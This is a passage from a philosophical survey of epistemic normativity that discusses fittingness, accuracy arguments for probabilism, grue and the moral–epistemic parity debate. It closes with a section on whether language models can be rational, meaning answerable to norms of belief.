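Worsnip's own view starts from other attitudes, such as fear. A tiger that is about to pounce merits fear, so philosophers call fear of it *fitting*. Now suppose that tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack anyone who feels it. Being afraid would serve none of your goals, but the tiger would be just as dangerous and your fear just as fitting. Worsnip holds that evidence makes a belief fitting in roughly the way that danger makes fear fitting, so the census makes belief in the claim about unicycles fitting whether or not anybody wants to know.

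On this account, epistemic reasons are the considerations that bear on whether a belief is fitting. The angel's offer and the anxiety disorder don't bear on that, even if they give someone a reason to try to change what she believes. The account also treats belief like hope, regret and admiration. Instrumentalists have trouble explaining these attitudes, because it is hard to believe that everyone has a goal of regretting all and only what is regrettable.

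Instrumentalists often say that their view is less mysterious because it needs only goals and ways of achieving them. Worsnip compares the principle that you have a strong reason to believe a claim when your evidence supports it with the principle that you have a strong reason to believe a claim when believing it would further your goals. The two have the same form, and he sees no reason why the second should be less mysterious. Korsgaard and others deny that merely adopting a goal gives anyone a reason to pursue it. Instrumentalists also say that following the evidence is the means to true belief, so they need facts about what the evidence supports, and nobody's goals determine those facts.

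Rowland holds that the standard for belief has authority because understanding the world is good in itself. Worsnip denies that reasons of fit reduce to value. On his view, evidence can count in favour of believing the right number of unicycles even if having that belief isn't good in any way. He leaves open whether a belief is fitting when it is true or when the evidence supports it, and he says little about what makes one thing evidence for another. On his account, Ana should follow the evidence about trains, but he doesn't explain how confident that evidence should make her.

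### Belief as a shot at the truth

Carter agrees with Worsnip that practical goals don't determine whether a belief is justified, but he thinks an aim does. On his view, which develops work by Ernest Sosa, believing is an attempt to get something right, and we can assess it much as we assess a shot in basketball. A shot is successful if it goes in, competent if the player takes it in a way that reliably succeeds, and *apt* if it goes in because it was competent. A true belief is successful, a justified belief is competent, and knowledge is apt belief.

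A shot can be excellent even if nobody should take it, as when an assassin's shot is skilful but morally abominable. Likewise, someone who reads the census and believes the figure may know how many unicycles there are, but Carter denies that this gives her a reason to have the belief. He thinks there are real reasons about inquiry, such as reasons to look into important questions and not to spend a life on trivial ones, but these belong to ethics and have no bearing on whether a particular belief is true.

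The believer need not have chosen this aim. For example, a driver may believe that a car has just passed her even though she never asked herself whether one had. Carter says such beliefs aim at truth in the way that a biological state can have a function. When someone deliberately considers a question, she also intends to get it right through competence rather than luck. The unicycle example is therefore hard to use against Carter's view, because even if the reader of the census wanted nothing from the number, forming a belief about it is already an attempt to be right.

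Worsnip replies that a basketball does not merit being thrown. Shots can succeed or fail, but they are not responses to something that merits them, as fear is a response to danger. He therefore thinks that belief, unlike basketball, gives rise to real reasons. *Epistemic normativity as autotelic* (2025) also questions the sporting comparison, arguing that judging and suspending judgement are unlike archery. We assess an archer's shot by a result beyond the shot itself, whether the arrow ends up in the target. The alternative, given in the paper's title, is that the standard for judging is internal to judging.

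### Norms that help people trust each other

Hannon and Woodard defend instrumentalism by appealing to a community's goals rather than an individual's. Nobody can discover everything they need to know, so people rely on what others tell them. But people are tempted to believe what they want to be true, or to settle for thin evidence, and their mistakes spread to anyone who trusts them. A community can reduce this problem by getting everyone to follow the same rules for forming beliefs. Sinan Dogramaci, whose work Hannon and Woodard draw on, points out that if I know you follow my rules, I can expect you to draw the conclusion I would draw from your evidence, so I can take your word for it without seeing the evidence myself.

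People enforce these rules by calling beliefs irrational, trusting careless believers less and teaching children to ask for evidence. Most people come to value following the rules for its own sake, and Hannon and Woodard think the system works better because they do. The system would work badly if people could excuse themselves by saying they didn't care about the truth. That is why we criticise the man who ignores good evidence of his wife's affair, even if ignoring it saves his marriage.

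Hannon and Woodard say that epistemic norms apply to everyone, whatever their goals, but do not always give everyone a reason to comply. Someone who ignores the evidence and has nothing to gain from following it might be doing what he ought not to do, yet have no reason to stop. Many philosophers will find this hard to accept because they think that "you ought to" implies "you have a reason to". Hannon and Woodard answer that such people would be very rare, and that we can still criticise them.

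A more serious difficulty is that people can coordinate on bad rules. If everyone in a village trusted the same unreliable oracle, they could predict one another's conclusions perfectly and still be wrong about the harvest. Hannon and Woodard have in mind rules that generally lead to truth, which excludes the oracle. But then the need to coordinate explains only why people share and enforce a rule. What makes the rule good is its tendency to produce true beliefs. Hannon and Woodard themselves think we should judge epistemic norms by their usefulness, and that asking whether they are the true norms is misguided. If they are right, the standard for belief depends on something communities want, though not on what any one member wants.

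### Why credences should add up

How much evidence a person needs before she believes something may depend on what she cares about. Suppose we score a true belief as 1, a false belief as −*k* and suspending judgement as 0. Believing a claim then has a positive expected score only if the claim is more probable than *k*/(1 + *k*). Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still have different thresholds for belief. Someone who thinks a false belief is as bad as a true one is good (*k* = 1) should believe anything more than 50% likely, while someone who thinks it is nine times as bad (*k* = 9) should wait until the claim is more than 90% likely.

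Credences avoid the need for a threshold, and a mathematical argument addresses which combinations of them are acceptable. The argument uses a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. We count each true claim as 1 and each false one as 0, square the difference between that number and the person's credence in the claim, and add up the squares. The total is a penalty, so lower is better.

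Let *p* be the claim that the train will arrive by ten. Suppose that Ben has a credence of 0.6 in *p* and also 0.6 in not-*p*. These are incoherent, since the probabilities of a claim and its negation have to add up to 1. Compare them with credences of 0.5 in each:

| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Penalty if *p* is true | Penalty if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
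| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

Ben would be closer to the truth with 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the train does, and he can work this out without looking at the timetable.

The same thing happens with any two credences that don't add up to 1. Call them *a* and *b*, and let *d* = *a* + *b* − 1 be the amount by which they miss. If we subtract *d*/2 from each, they add up to 1. When *p* is true, the new penalty is:

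(1 − *a* + *d*/2)² + (*b* − *d*/2)² = (1 − *a*)² + *b*² − *d*²/2

The penalty falls by *d*²/2 whether *p* is true or false. In Ben's case *d* is 0.2, so his penalty falls by 0.02. Credences that add up to 1 can't be improved in this way, because any change that lowers the penalty if *p* is true raises it if *p* is false. Bruno de Finetti proved a more general version of this result for larger sets of claims, and philosophers have since used it to argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability.

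The argument depends on squaring the differences. If we added them up without squaring, both of Ben's options would score 1 and neither would be better. Defenders of the Brier measure reply that unsquared differences reward exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in *p* would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she kept that credence. If she became certain of *p*, she would expect only 0.4. A measure of accuracy shouldn't give someone who is 60% confident a reason to become certain. On the Brier measure, she expects the lowest penalty by staying at 0.6. Several other measures have this property, and similar arguments work for many of them.

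The argument also doesn't determine which coherent credences to adopt. Suppose that Ben knows the train arrives by ten on 90% of mornings and has a credence of 0.9 in *p*, but carelessly has 0.3 in not-*p*. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower his penalty whatever happens. Yet his evidence supports 0.9 and 0.1, which would raise his penalty from 1.30 to 1.62 if the train is late. The calculation shows that something is wrong with his credences, but he needs the train's record to know how to fix them.

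If the train is on time, moving from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 also makes Ben less accurate about *p* but more accurate about not-*p*, a small trade-off of the kind Berker objects to. This trade-off looks less objectionable than the angel's bargain, perhaps because both credences concern the same question.

### Where credences start

Two people can have coherent credences, see the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a company opens a new train line. Ana and Ben both think it is either a good service, on time on 90% of mornings, or a poor one, on time on 50%. Ana starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is good. Ben has had bad experiences with new lines and starts with 0.1.

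The train is then on time three mornings in a row. A good service would do this with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a poor one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the evidence favours a good service by a factor of about 5.8. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, which comes from Bayes's theorem, each person multiplies their odds by this factor. Ana's odds rise from 1:1 to about 5.8:1, a credence of 0.85. Ben's rise from 1:9 to about 0.65:1, a credence of 0.39.

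This affects what they should do. Ana's credence that the next train will be on time is now 0.84, and Ben's is 0.66. If driving gets them there by ten on 80% of mornings, and nothing else matters, Ana should take the train and Ben should drive. After ten punctual mornings in a row, Ana's credence that the service is good would be above 0.99 and Ben's above 0.97, and both should take the train. People's credences often converge like this as they get more evidence, but they may have to act before that happens.

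The rule that people with no evidence should treat all possibilities as equally likely can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. Suppose we know only that a 60-mile journey takes between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that it takes less than an hour and a half is one half. But we also know that the average speed is between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and the journey takes less than an hour and a half if that speed is above 40. If every speed is equally likely, the probability of this is two thirds.

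Some philosophers conclude that there is often no single correct starting credence, and that Ana and Ben may both be reasonable. Others think that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, even if nobody knows how to calculate it. The accuracy argument can't settle this disagreement, because Ana's and Ben's credences are both coherent throughout.

### Grue

After enough punctual mornings, Ana and Ben nearly agree. But Nelson Goodman described a disagreement that no amount of past evidence can reduce. Something is *grue* if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before 2030. Every emerald anyone has observed so far is both green and grue.

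Under one rule for learning from experience, we should expect emeralds to go on being green. Under a rival rule, we should expect them to go on being grue, which means green if found by now and blue if found later. The rules agree about every emerald found so far, but for one first dug up in 2031, the first rule predicts green and the rival predicts blue. Nobody follows the rival rule, and it is surprisingly difficult to explain why doing so would be unreasonable.

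A perfect record doesn't favour the green rule over the grue rule, because both have one. Coherence doesn't favour it either. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that all emeralds are green and 0.5 that all are grue. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that emeralds found before 2030 will be green, so finding a million green ones before then leaves her credences unchanged. Someone who starts with 0.99 and 0.01 will keep those credences too, and both people are coherent. The goal of truth doesn't help, because people following either rule could care only about being right about emeralds.

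Goodman argued that whether "green" or "grue" needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. This was his answer to the obvious complaint that only "grue" needs one. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and somebody first observes it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody observes it before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if somebody observes the thing before 2030 and bleen if nobody does.

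Goodman thought the difference was that people have long used "green" to make predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". On his view, the correct prediction about the next emerald depends partly on how people have talked and reasoned. Other philosophers say that green things really resemble each other and that grue things, taken together, do not. That would make the standard independent of human habits, but we would still need a reason to think that our words pick out the real resemblances.

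## Does human agreement on these claims come from shared standards or shared values?

Nearly everyone expects the next emerald to be green, but philosophers still disagree about what justifies that expectation. People can therefore agree on what to believe without agreeing on why, so their agreement alone doesn't show where it comes from. Three explanations should be kept separate because they lead to different predictions about what happens when people's values change or someone makes a mistake.

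One explanation for the agreement is that people share a standard, so anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer, whatever they care about. If Ana stopped objecting to slaughter tomorrow, she would still say the train is the surest way to reach the gates by ten. If Ben had based his advice for a Tuesday on the Sunday timetable, he would take it back as soon as somebody pointed out the mistake.

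People may also agree because they share values. Two friends may agree that the restaurant by the river is the best in town just because they both like fish. If one of them stopped liking fish, they would no longer agree, and neither could show the other that she was mistaken.

The remaining possibility is that nearly everyone has one particular goal, which looks like a standard because nobody meets anyone without it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Normative Web*, a 2007 book by the philosopher Terence Cuneo, illustrates this with an imaginary book about fishing. The fishing book records which methods catch the most fish and which use up scarce materials. Intelligent cows admire its accuracy but have no practical interest in it. Intelligent seals agree with the cows about every fact in the book, but they also treat those facts as advice, and they come to use their word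 for an efficient fisher as the name of a virtue. Seals who had never met a cow might well suppose that anyone who understood the book had reason to follow it. The reviewer thinks evidence matters to humans in a similar way. On this view, we all have an interest in getting things right, and we use words like "ought" to endorse that interest.

| | Someone's other values change | Somebody points out her mistake | She lacks the common goal |
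|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Her verdict stays the same | She concedes it | The verdict still holds for her |
| Shared values | Her verdict may change | She may see no mistake | No single goal is involved |
| One common goal | Her verdict stays the same | She concedes it | The verdict no longer holds for her |

A standard and a universal goal differ only in the last column, so distinguishing them requires unusual people or unusual questions rather than everyday cases.

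### Agreement about means

The usual rule for judging claims about means takes a person's values as inputs. One such claim is that Ben should drive because being late costs him £100. If everyone at the slaughterhouse agrees that driving is the sensible choice, they probably all face the same penalty. A new contract that doubled the penalty would make the train the better choice for all of them. Their verdict would then change with their values, even though they had followed the same rule. A fair test therefore keeps fixed the goals that a claim mentions and changes everything else.

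People can agree on claims about how to achieve a single goal without sharing that goal. Someone horrified by murder can still agree with Finlay that poison is a good way to commit one undetected. Someone with no wish to travel can read a timetable and correctly identify the surest way of arriving by ten. A shared goal isn't needed to explain this agreement, because the claim itself specifies the goal. This is good evidence that people who agree about such claims share a standard.

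The evidence for shared standards is weaker when people dispute the rule itself. Leonard Savage reversed one of his Allais choices after he saw that they broke the independence principle, as someone would who accepted the principle as a standard. But he had helped to found the theory that contains the principle, so he was more likely than most people to give way to it. Other people have understood the same argument and kept their original choices, and Buchak has built a theory on which they are right to do so. By contrast, nobody who has calculated the value of driving as £75, and then sees that 0.8 × £100 − £15 is £65, keeps to £75 because he is cautious. People seem to share the arithmetic and the rule of choosing the means most likely to achieve a single goal, but it is much less clear that they share all of expected utility theory.

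### Cuneo's parity argument

It is tempting to say that people disagree about morals because their values differ, and agree about evidence because they share a standard. Cuneo argues that moral and epistemic judgements are too alike for this. By an epistemic fact he means something like the fact that Ana is justified in believing that the train is not running. His main argument, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives it, has two premises leading to a first conclusion, and a third premise leading to a second:

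1. Without moral facts, there would be no epistemic facts either.
2. But there are epistemic facts.
3. There must therefore be moral facts too.
4. Moral realism is correct if there are any moral facts.
5. Moral realism is therefore correct.

Moral realism is the view that some things really are right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them. Cuneo's argument for it mostly defends the first premise, that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, such as facts about which beliefs are justified. Cuneo lists six features that make philosophers suspicious of moral facts and argues that epistemic facts have all six. Two acts can't differ in wrongness, or two beliefs in justification, unless they also differ in some ordinary way, such as the evidence behind the beliefs. Moral reasons and reasons for belief both seem to apply to people whatever they want. Moral facts don't fit neatly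 into a scientific picture of the world or obviously explain anything else that happens in it, and Cuneo thinks the same is true of epistemic facts.

The comparison looks less secure for the last two features, motivation and disagreement. Moral reasons are supposed to move people to act, whereas nobody decides to believe something. Cuneo answers that moral reasons can bear on what to believe, and epistemic reasons on what to intend, so the two are closer than they look. On disagreement, he points out that moral disputes involve disputes about human nature and the credibility of religious claims, which are partly disputes about evidence.

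Ana and Ben agree about what the station board shows, but they may disagree about how strongly a cow's behaviour suggests that it is afraid. If so, some of their moral disagreement is really a disagreement about evidence. People may agree about evidence most easily on subjects like trains, where they have little reason to resist the conclusion and will soon find out whether they were right.

Cuneo defends the second premise by attacking its alternatives. He argues that anyone who denies that there are epistemic facts has to admit that nobody has any reason to believe her. Against the view that epistemic facts depend on a person's goals, he gives the example of a man whose goal is always to think the worst of you. If this man sees you rescue children from a fire, he is justified in believing that you are brave, even though he didn't want to believe it. Cuneo defends the third premise (step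 4 in the list) only briefly.

A philosopher who is sure that there are no moral facts can also use the argument in reverse, accepting its first premise and concluding that there are no epistemic facts either. Bart Streumer does roughly this. He accepts that, if he is right, there is no reason to believe his own theory, but he denies that this makes the theory false.

### Evidence without a "should"

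Christopher Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, rejects the comparison instead. A moral error theorist holds that all moral judgements are mistaken because they rest on the false assumption that people have reasons to act that don't depend on their desires or on social convention. Cuneo's argument threatens this view because reasons for belief also seem not to depend on desires or convention.

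Cowie starts with a departure board that says his train leaves at 08:25. The board is evidence in the sense that it makes a claim more probable. If *h* is the claim, *e* the evidence and *b* whatever else we take for granted, then *e* supports *h* when:

P(*h*, given *e* and *b*) > P(*h*, given *b*)

Suppose that 5% of trains are cancelled, and that 90% of the trains the board lists as cancelled really are. A notice on the board then raises the probability that a train is cancelled from 5% to 90%. An error theorist can accept this. She denies only that anyone has a reason to believe the train is cancelled, if a reason is something that applies to people regardless of what they want.

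Cowie asks whether reasons for belief are relations of this kind. If they are not, the error theorist can accept the probabilities and deny the reasons. This is hard to accept, but so is her existing denial that torturing the innocent is wrong. Her view also fits trivial matters, such as the number of unicycles in Mexico City, where Cowie thinks evidence supports the truth of a claim without counting in favour of anyone's believing it. He compares reasons for belief to legal reasons. In a country with unjust laws, a person can have a legal reason to do something terrible but no real reason to do it.

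If reasons for belief are relations of probability, on the other hand, they apply to everyone but are no more mysterious than probabilities. Moral reasons have no such explanation, so the comparison between moral reasons and reasons for belief fails. Cowie concludes that Cuneo's argument fails either way. Someone might object that probabilities are just as mysterious as moral reasons. Cowie replies that science can't do without probabilities, whereas it is much less clear that science needs facts about what anyone ought to do. Another objection, which Chrisman raised against Finlay, is that probability is itself about what people ought to believe. Cowie answers that this is a separate theory, and that Cuneo's kind of argument doesn't seem to depend on it.

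Cowie's dilemma suggests that agreement about evidence has two parts. Ana and Ben agree that the notice makes a cancellation likely, and that they should therefore believe there will be one. They don't need a shared goal to agree on the first point, just as the cows didn't need an interest in fish to agree with the seals. Their agreement on the second could still depend on something they both want.

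Chris Heathwood denies that there is a second point to agree on. He first argued for this in *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009), a discussion of Cuneo's book, and defended it in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity* (2018). In the first version of his view, "it is reasonable for Sally to believe that it rained" and "it is likely, given Sally's evidence, that it rained" state the same fact.

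Heathwood's argument depends on how we react to people who accept one statement and reject a related one. Suppose you think that only pleasure is good in itself, and a colleague says that pleasure in another person's pain is worth nothing. You would think she was wrong, but not that she had misunderstood the word "good". If she said that Joe isn't an uncle because his sister's only child is a girl, you would think she had misunderstood the word "uncle". Now suppose Sally sees wet streets and agrees that it has very probably rained, but says it wouldn't be reasonable for her to believe that it has. Heathwood thinks she sounds like the person who is confused about uncles. Her remark would make sense if "reasonable" meant "good for me", as when Pascal recommended belief in God for the sake of the reward, but that is a different sense of the word.

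Rowland objected to a related definition, on which a reason to believe something is any fact that makes it more probable. The fact that he is in his office today makes it more probable that he will die there today, but it hardly seems a reason to think he will. Heathwood answers that it is a reason, though a tiny one. If two people both irrationally believe that Rowland will die in his office today, but one of them knows that he isn't there, she is the more irrational. The best explanation is that the other person has at least one thing in favour of his belief. Anyone who still disagrees can say instead that the fact is a reason to raise one's credence very slightly.

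Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou, in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, describe a visitor who sees a table in a room but misses a small sign by the door explaining that the table is part of a realistic mural. It seems reasonable for her to believe that there is a table, although the available evidence makes this unlikely. They suspect that a correct definition must mention the evidence she *ought* to take into account, which would bring back the word Heathwood wants to explain. Heathwood replies that a sign she never noticed isn't part of her evidence.

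Grue poses a bigger difficulty. People who follow the green rule and people who follow the grue rule could both accept Heathwood's definition, that it is reasonable to believe what is likely on the evidence, and still expect emeralds of different colours in 2031. To say who is right, Heathwood needs an account of what makes a prediction likely, which was the original problem. His definition may be correct, but it can't explain why everybody chooses green.

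Philosophers also disagree about how people react to examples like Sally's. Daniel Greco argued in 2015 that epistemic questions are open in the same way moral ones are, and *Epistemological closed questions* defends the opposite view against him. Heathwood is a moral realist and would have liked Cuneo's argument to work. He has also accepted that, if he is right, epistemic normativity is in a sense not real normativity, because calling a belief unreasonable doesn't mean that anyone really has to give it up.

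### Belief and games

Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, thinks that nobody can accept that they have evidence for a claim while denying that they have a reason to believe it. His example is someone who says, "I have evidence that the train is cancelled, but no reason to believe it." G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though both halves could easily be true. Campbell thinks the remark about evidence is worse, because it is doubtful that it could be true.

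He says the same about trivial matters. If people had reason to believe only what interested them, a child bored by mathematics would have no reason to believe that 2+2=4. People can choose which questions to look into, but once they have evidence, they have a reason to believe what it supports. Campbell compares this to making a promise. Nobody has to make one, but anyone who does is bound by it, whatever she later wants.

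Campbell answers Cowie's comparison with rules and institutions by pointing out that people can change the rules of a game and still have a game. Chess players could, for example, let the king castle through check, which the present rules forbid. But he doubts that anyone could replace belief with a state that represented the world but had no connection with evidence. Suppose Abe says that all tigers eat meat, and explorers then find plant-eating animals on another planet that are genetically similar to tigers but unrelated to them. The discovery refutes Abe only if these animals count as tigers, and deciding what counts as a tiger also decides what counts as evidence for his claim. Campbell thinks that if nothing counted as evidence for or against the claim, Abe would have no definite belief that could be right or wrong.

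Disagreements about the rules of a game also differ from disagreements about what kind of animal something is. If two players can't agree whether a ball caught in the air beyond the line is out of play, each can start a game with her own rule, and they no longer disagree. But two people who can't agree whether the new animals are tigers will still disagree after they go their separate ways.

If Campbell is right, people agree about evidence because they couldn't think about the world without accepting some standard for it. That would be a shared standard in the strongest sense, but his argument seems to prove less. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines someone whose attitudes take no account of evidence but guide his behaviour just as beliefs do. It would be more natural to say that he has beliefs, and that being made that way is a disaster for him. Campbell also admits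 that he still has to explain animals, which seem to have beliefs without being able to reflect on their evidence. And even if every thinker has to respect evidence in general, it doesn't follow that every piece of evidence gives her a reason.

Some defenders of Cuneo's argument, including Cuneo himself, deny that it does. In their review of Cowie's 2020 book *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, Cuneo and Case say that a person has a real reason to believe something only if believing it would contribute to states such as understanding or wisdom, or if failing to believe it would leave her ignorant or bull-headed. Trivial truths usually meet neither condition. On this view, the reader of the unicycle census has strong evidence for the figure but typically no real reason to believe it.

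In the book, Cowie imagines a student who asks why he should follow the evidence at all. Cowie thinks the obvious answer is that it will benefit the student, and that epistemic norms get their authority from this benefit. If so, people agree that they should follow the evidence because they all want to do well. Cuneo and Case test this with the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whose machines look after them so well that they could satisfy every desire without thinking clearly. They believe that even these people would have real reasons to avoid ignorance and superstition, but accept that Cowie may not share this intuition.

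An unusual case like this could distinguish a standard from a goal that everyone happens to have, but the two sides react to it differently. Even Cuneo and Case explain the passengers' reasons by saying that understanding and wisdom are good and ignorance is bad. They disagree with Cowie about which good makes evidence worth following, but neither side thinks that this good determines what the evidence supports.

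Cuneo and Case also argue that Cowie's appeal to advantage threatens the error theory he wants to protect. If people have a reason to look after their own interests regardless of what they want, there are reasons of the kind error theorists reject. If they have such a reason only because they want to do well, then perhaps moral reasons depend on desires in the same way, and moral judgements aren't all mistaken.

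### Belief and approval

Expressivists hold that calling something wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing it. Some extend this view to judgements about belief, so that saying "Ana should believe the board" expresses approval of a way of forming beliefs. Beddor defends a general account of this type in *Moral and Epistemic Evaluations*. He argues that there are several kinds of approval, and that moral and epistemic judgements resemble each other because moral and epistemic approval play similar roles in people's minds.

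Part of Beddor's evidence is linguistic. English speakers say both "You ought to help those in need" and "You ought to believe in evolution". He gives matching pairs of sentences in Italian, German, Serbian, Afrikaans, Filipino and Japanese, and in each language the same word is used in both. Speakers of Thai, Korean and Mandarin told him their languages work the same way. This makes it unlikely that the double use of "ought" is an accident of English.

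The use of "ought" for morals, evidence and trains is only weak evidence that attitudes are involved. On the standard linguistic theory, context can supply any list of ideals, including the rules of a game, so we would expect the word to cover all three even if epistemic judgements expressed no attitude. Beddor himself notes that someone can think she ought, according to etiquette, to start with the outside fork, yet have no inclination to do so.

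His evidence about behaviour is more persuasive. People blame a flat-earther who explains away the evidence, though usually less angrily than they would blame a thief. They also expect epistemic judgements to have some effect on the person who makes them. If Poirot thinks he ought to find out where the butler was on the night of the murder, we expect him to be at least somewhat inclined to do it. Someone who called belief in God irrational but said she was a committed believer would puzzle most people. There are exceptions, such as a parent who is convinced she ought to believe her child is guilty but can't, much as people can fail to do what they think is right.

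All this suggests that people care about following the evidence, which a shared standard alone would not explain. But the standard they care about might exist whether or not they care about it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who is sympathetic to expressivism, distinguishes the standard from the caring. If he says that people who follow certain rules for forming beliefs are right more often, he is making a factual claim that even someone who didn't care about being right could accept. He expresses an attitude only when he adds that you therefore ought to follow those rules.

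On this version of expressivism, changing someone's moral or political values needn't change what she thinks the evidence supports. Ana and Ben both approve of consulting station boards, and they would still approve if they changed their minds about meat. Expressivism about belief therefore resembles the explanation that appeals to one common goal. It differs from the case of the two friends who like fish because the shared attitude is towards a general way of forming beliefs, not towards a particular conclusion.

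Cuneo objects that we also judge epistemic judgements. A person can say that a colleague's view about who is justified is itself probably true, which would make no sense if the view merely voiced an attitude. The reviewer replies that things can have epistemic merit without being true or false, as a policy of avoiding contradictions does because it leads to more true beliefs. That explains how an expressivist can praise a policy, but it does not fully explain why people call such judgements true.

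### Natural selection

If people share an attitude to evidence, evolution may explain why. Sharon Street, whose 2009 paper Campbell discusses, notes that every tiger people have met has eaten meat, and that most of us treat this as a reason to believe the next one will too. Street argues that it is a reason only because of our evaluative attitudes, particularly those of the person deciding what to believe.

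Her argument resembles her better-known one in ethics. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed us towards them. A realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. A simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not doing so was right.

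Street can say this about beliefs too, even though being right about tigers helped our ancestors survive. To explain their survival, we need to say that tigers eat meat and that people who expected this stayed away. We don't need to add that those people believed what they should have believed. So Street can accept that evolution made us good at predicting what tigers do and still say that the "should" comes from us. She holds that the link between belief and evidence is built into the concept of belief, as certain moves are built into chess, and that it has authority only for people who care about it.

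The argument supports the view that the "should" comes from a shared attitude, but it also gives us reason to think that people share reliable ways of judging what is likely. Our ancestors faced the same tigers whatever they valued. This would explain why people with very different morals readily agree about everyday dangers but agree less about the distant past or the existence of God, where mistakes have seldom been fatal.

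Selection for accurate prediction does not explain why everybody prefers green to grue. Until 2030, a tribe that followed the grue rule would make the same predictions as everyone else about the emeralds it found, and so would survive equally well. If evolution did give us the green rule, it must have done so for some other reason, such as that the rule is easier for a brain to follow.

### Choosing between standards

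Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, argues that if people share a standard for belief that is merely formal, like the rules of a game, this doesn't explain why anyone should care about it. If the standard only sorts beliefs into better and worse, then someone who understands it perfectly but takes no interest in it has made no mistake, and Perrine thinks that person has made one. Pointing out that true beliefs help people stay alive doesn't answer him, because that only gives people a reason to want true beliefs as a means to staying alive.

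Perrine adds that there are too many formal standards. Suppose some philosophers think that true beliefs and skilfully formed beliefs both have epistemic value. We can invent two other kinds of value: epistemic\* value, which only true beliefs have, and epistemic\*\* value, which only justified beliefs have. The philosophers may be right about epistemic value, but someone can still ask why we should use their standard rather than the others. They might answer that theirs fits the aim of inquiry. Perrine replies that epistemic\* value fits the aim of a corresponding activity, inquiry\*.

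Perrine also doesn't think that people's inability to avoid using a standard gives them a reason to follow it. Even if Zeus made Sisyphus unable to stop wanting to roll his boulder up the hill, Sisyphus could still wonder whether he had any reason to do it. Similarly, if evolution had made everyone favour members of their own group when they reason, we might try to correct for this even if we could never entirely stop. Perrine concludes that epistemic value must be a kind of real value, which it is appropriate to care about for its own sake.

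This is a strong objection to anyone who says that a formal standard has authority, but Perrine is asking why people *should* use a standard, and their agreement requires only that they *do* use it. He considers the suggestion that people use the ordinary standard out of habit or because the alternatives are more difficult, and objects that such facts vary between populations and could change tomorrow. Habit and convenience would therefore be a poor justification for the standard, but they might be enough to explain why people agree today.

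People also sometimes argue about which standard to use while seeming to argue about the facts. Suppose a railway company counts a train as on time if it arrives within five minutes of the timetable. Ana's train is due at ten and arrives at four minutes past. The company says it was on time, and Ana says it was late. Both know when it arrived, and each knows what the other means. They are arguing about how to use the words "on time", because a refund depends on it. Philosophers of language call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

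Two jurors can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to believe the defendant is guilty. Suppose both have a credence of 0.8 that he is guilty, but the first juror's threshold for belief is 0.5 and the second's is 0.9. The first says "We should believe he did it" and the second says "We shouldn't". They differ in how much they mind being wrong, which is a difference in values, even though they sound as if they have read the evidence differently.

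Heathwood's Sally might be doing something similar when she says that it wouldn't be reasonable to believe it has rained. She may be recommending that people keep the word "reasonable" for near-certainties. We might reject her proposal, but she wouldn't be confused about what the word means now. Beddor reports that when students first hear the argument that we can't rule out being deceived about everything, some conclude that we ought to suspend belief in the external world, while others find this absurd. They still disagree after he makes clear that the person in the example is not being deceived, which he takes as a sign that epistemic judgements express attitudes. But the students may be disagreeing about how demanding the standard for belief should be, or about how probable the ordinary view is given the evidence of the senses, and only the first of these looks like a difference in values.

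Disputes about standards don't always come from different values. In Newcomb's problem, both sides want as much money as possible, but they disagree about whether to count what a choice indicates or only what it causes. Agreement also doesn't show that people have considered an alternative. Nobody argues for the grue rule, so nobody has had to persuade others to use the green rule.

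## Can a language model be answerable to a standard of correctness?

If Ben believes that a train leaves at 9:20 when it leaves at 9:10, something is wrong with his belief. If a language model gives the same wrong time, its answer is false, but it is less clear that the model has made a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A toaster is *arational* because norms of rationality don't apply to it, while a person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she breaks norms that do apply to her. An arational model could produce false sentences without breaking any norm.

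Hofweber and colleagues call a system rational if its behaviour comes from internal states that represent the world, as a person's behaviour comes from her beliefs, and if those states are as they should be. Good answers alone don't show that a model meets this standard. Engineers sometimes use the word less strictly, for any system that works properly.

### The argument from training

Hofweber and colleagues begin by granting that some states inside a model represent the world, which many philosophers dispute. Their argument about pre-trained models then goes roughly like this:

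- A belief is defective if it is false.
- A state inside a pre-trained model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text.
- So no state inside a pre-trained model is a belief.

Suppose the timetable changed last month, but nearly every page in the training text gives the old time. A model that represents the old time will predict those pages well, and correcting it would make its predictions worse. Training has set only one standard, which is accurate prediction, and by that standard the true representation would be faulty. Even if the model had a detailed picture of the whole railway, the truth of that picture would matter only as a means to prediction.

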